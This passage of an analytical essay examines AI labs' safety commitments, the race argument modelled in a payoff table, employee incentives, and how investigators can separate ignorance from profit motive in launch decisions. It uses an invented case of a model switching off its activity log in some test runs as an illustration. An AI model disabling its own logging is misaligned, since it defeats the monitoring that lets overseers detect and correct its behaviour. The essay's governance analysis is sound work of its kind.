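The promise was also weaker than it sounded. A fifth of the 2023 capacity, spread evenly over four years, is 5 percent of that capacity each year. If OpenAI's total capacity doubled every year, the team's share would have shrunk to about 0.6 percent by the fourth year, even if OpenAI had fully kept the promise. A board that wants to support safety research should set that research's share of each year's total capacity and ask for the actual figure every quarter. The 20 percent that OpenAI now reports for monitoring is measured against the model activity being monitored and includes no long-term research.

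Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to halting development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. In February 2026, before that commitment had required a halt, the company removed it, explaining that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for, according to Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Supporters of the change added that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

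The timing invites suspicion because, that same month, Anthropic was relying on its survey of 16 employees to judge whether its newest model had crossed a threshold in the old policy. A critic could say that the company moved the threshold just as its models reached it. A defender could say that a threshold nobody can measure is a bad rule, and that people only discover this when a model gets close. Drafts of the new policy from 2025 would help settle this. If staff were already complaining that the rules were unworkable when models were far from the threshold, the defender is probably right.

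Nolan reported OpenAI's decision of August 28 as the start of a new model, stronger than Astra. OpenAI wrote that it had restarted a large run on that date, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The two descriptions probably refer to the same run. If so, OpenAI stopped, raised its standards and continued, as it had said it would.

OpenAI may have restarted training too soon. Much of its new escalation plan was unfinished in August, and the company had to pause training again in September. It did not publish its proposal for safety documentation until September 28, a month after the restart. An investigator should ask what documentation existed on August 28 and who had read it.

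### The race argument in numbers

Leaders who continue despite serious worries usually explain that a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. An example with invented numbers shows why this persuades people. A chief executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if their own company leads the field and 20 percent if a rival does. If both companies slowed down, the chance would be 10 percent. If both continue, each is equally likely to lead, so the chance is 17.5 percent.

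| | Rival continues | Rival slows down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company continues | 17.5% | 15% |
| Company slows down | 20% | 10% |

If the rival continues, the chief executive should continue too, because 17.5 percent is better than 20. The rival's chief executive reasons the same way, so both end up at 17.5 percent, although both would prefer 10.

With these numbers, a chief executive who could be sure that the rival would slow down would do the same, since 10 percent is better than 15. People often call this a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. The chief executive here has no way to check whether the rival has slowed down, so a leader who sincerely holds these views should work very hard for an agreement with inspections.

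Money can turn the situation into a real prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a chief executive would accept six extra percentage points of risk in return for the profits and prestige of leading. If the rival slows down, continuing then seems as attractive to the executive as a 9 percent risk, which is better than the 10 percent risk of slowing down too. This leader will say the same things about reckless rivals as one who would accept a slowdown, but will find a fault in every agreement. A regulator can learn which kind of leader they face by offering a slowdown that both sides can verify.

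The argument also leaves out the effect of racing on the risk itself. A rival with a competitor close behind may skip a month of testing, and so may the company. Continuing makes catastrophe less likely only if

(chance that continuing puts the company in the lead) × (how much safer it is than the rival) > (risk added by racing)

In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 percentage points. If racing adds three points, the chance of catastrophe is 20.5 percent if the company continues and 20 percent if it stops. The chief executive should stop, even without any agreement and even if the company is the more careful one.

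The company may not be the safer one. The leaders of several companies each believe theirs is the safest, and at most one of them is right. Suppose our chief executive admits a 30 percent chance that the rival is safer by five points. The expected advantage falls from five points to 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2, and the benefit of continuing falls from 2.5 points to one. The argument for continuing then fails if racing adds more than one point of risk. An outside evaluator with equal access to both companies could judge which is safer more reliably than the chief executive can.

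A company at the front can also study the most capable models and has more influence over legislation. Nolan wrote that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic hope more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe, and cited Jakub Pachocki for the most recent version of this idea. The idea has some merit, because weaker models may not show the faults that matter. But it is more a reason to stay near the front and study each model thoroughly before training the next one than a reason to be first.

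The race argument got a small test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks without waiting for others to agree to pause, and it still released Astra on September 3. Anthropic, which had written in February that pausing alone could make the world less safe, stopped part of its own training for several weeks. Short pauses by one company evidently don't put the most reckless developer in the lead. A six-month pause might, but no company has tried one.

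### How responsible employees can make up an irresponsible company

An essay on an online forum about AI safety argues that an AI company could risk destroying the world even if all its employees would rather not. According to the essay, a company is worth nothing if it goes bankrupt or if AI destroys the world, so a company that cared only about its finances would prefer a 5 percent chance of destroying the world to a 6 percent chance of going bankrupt.

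No sane employee would agree with that, and companies are made of employees. But their objections may never add up to a different decision, the essay argues, for reasons that need no villain:

- The company hires people who aren't worried, or who are worried but dislike confrontation. Nobody has to plan this. A manager who picks candidates for being "easy to work with" can produce the same result.
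- Information is divided. One person knows that a model failed a test, another knows that the fix is a month late, and a third knows that the launch date can't move. Each does their job properly, and the company releases a model that it knows, in a sense, to be unsafe.
- Objecting alone is expensive. The objector may lose a job, and the company will replace them with someone who does the work anyway.

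The last of these can silence a whole team. If 20 engineers all think a release is a mistake, but each will say so only after at least three others have, nobody speaks, and each concludes from the silence that the others approve. If three of them agreed to go first, the other 17 would soon object too.

The essay offers this as proof that such a thing could happen, not as a description of any company. In the discussion below it, the OpenAI employee who had said that for most people a job is just a job could think of only one person whom the company had arguably dismissed for acting on fears of catastrophe, and said the circumstances were complicated. The employee believed that others had acted on such fears just as much and kept their jobs. The employee evidently wrote this before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026.

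Someone replied that a company which makes worried people unwilling to join, and sidelines those it already has, is filtering them out even if nobody intends to. That describes the effect fairly, but the reason worried people leave still matters to a board. The board can dismiss a manager who is pushing them out, but if they are leaving because the work is stressful, it has to change the work.

Another commenter thought the essay had missed something just as important, which is that many employees sincerely believe their company makes the world safer by surviving, because it can do cheap and useful safety work that a replacement wouldn't bother with, and can argue for better laws. These employees don't need to be silenced, because they agree with the decision. The commenter found it worrying that people at so many companies believe this about their own employer. Chief executives have the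 same difficulty when they rank themselves.

OpenAI's staff quickly organised in 2023 to demand Altman's return, but many of them stood to gain financially if he came back. Organising to demand a delayed release would be much harder, because a delay would cost them money.

The essay's argument is also difficult to disprove. One commenter compared it with investigations of hiring discrimination, where real bias is often indirect but a determined accuser can find signs of it anywhere. If an investigator finds no biased hiring policy, a critic can say the bias lies in "culture fit", and if culture fit is harmless, in something subtler. Suspicion of a company's incentives should therefore lead to a check that the company could pass.

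### Telling ignorance from incentive

Suppose a company releases the model that switched off its activity log in four of fifty runs in the earlier invented case. One critic says the chief executive did not know about the danger, and another says the chief executive knew but wanted the money. An investigator can often find out which is true from the record of the decision.

If the signed approval and its attached papers don't mention the log, the chief executive may not have known about it. If they do, the reason given for going ahead should show whether the chief executive doubted the risk or believed it was real and went ahead anyway. But leaders sometimes leave awkward facts out of formal documents on a lawyer's advice, so the investigator should also read the messages from that week, and should ask for them early. Kahn noted that OpenAI had not preserved about 10 percent of the logs of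 its agents' activity around the breach, and had given the outside investigators only six days at its offices.

The investigator should then compare the reason the company gave in public with the one it used internally. The little evidence available supports OpenAI's stated reason for its pause fairly well. Axios reported that before the company published its full explanation, one of its engineers, Michael Dalton, told a security conference that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Executives later gave the same reason, although Dalton was also speaking in public. For the commitment Anthropic dropped, the investigator would compare the company's published reasons with the discussion among the people who drafted the change. The public explanation was honest if they wrote mostly about rivals and unworkable rules, but it left out the main reason if they wrote mostly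 about a model that was about to cross the line.

Comparing stated reasons with actual ones can also embarrass a company that looks good. It might announce a delay "for safety" when it was really short of chips, and a board that believed this would think the company's safety process had worked.

It is also revealing to see what happens when leaders learn something new. Before a further test of the log problem, the chief executive could write down what result would change the decision:

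> If the model switches off its log in more than 20 of 1,000 runs, we delay the launch by at least two weeks.

Suppose the result is 7 percent, which is over the limit. A chief executive who simply hadn't known about the problem will delay the launch. One who now argues that the limit should have been 10 percent was probably going to launch anyway. Some reasons for changing a limit are honest, such as a fault in the test, so someone with no stake in the launch should have to approve the change. OpenAI appears to have passed a test like this when it cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 after learning that the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects. This would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had set the pass mark before it saw the results, which it could show by publishing a dated copy.

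The same method works in reverse, when the incentives changed but the evidence did not. Suppose a rival brings its launch forward by a week, and the company cuts its own safety testing from ten days to four without learning anything new about the model. The competition must have caused the cut, unless the testers had found a faster method. A director could compare the company's testing schedules for the past two years with the dates of competitors' launches and look for tests that ended early.
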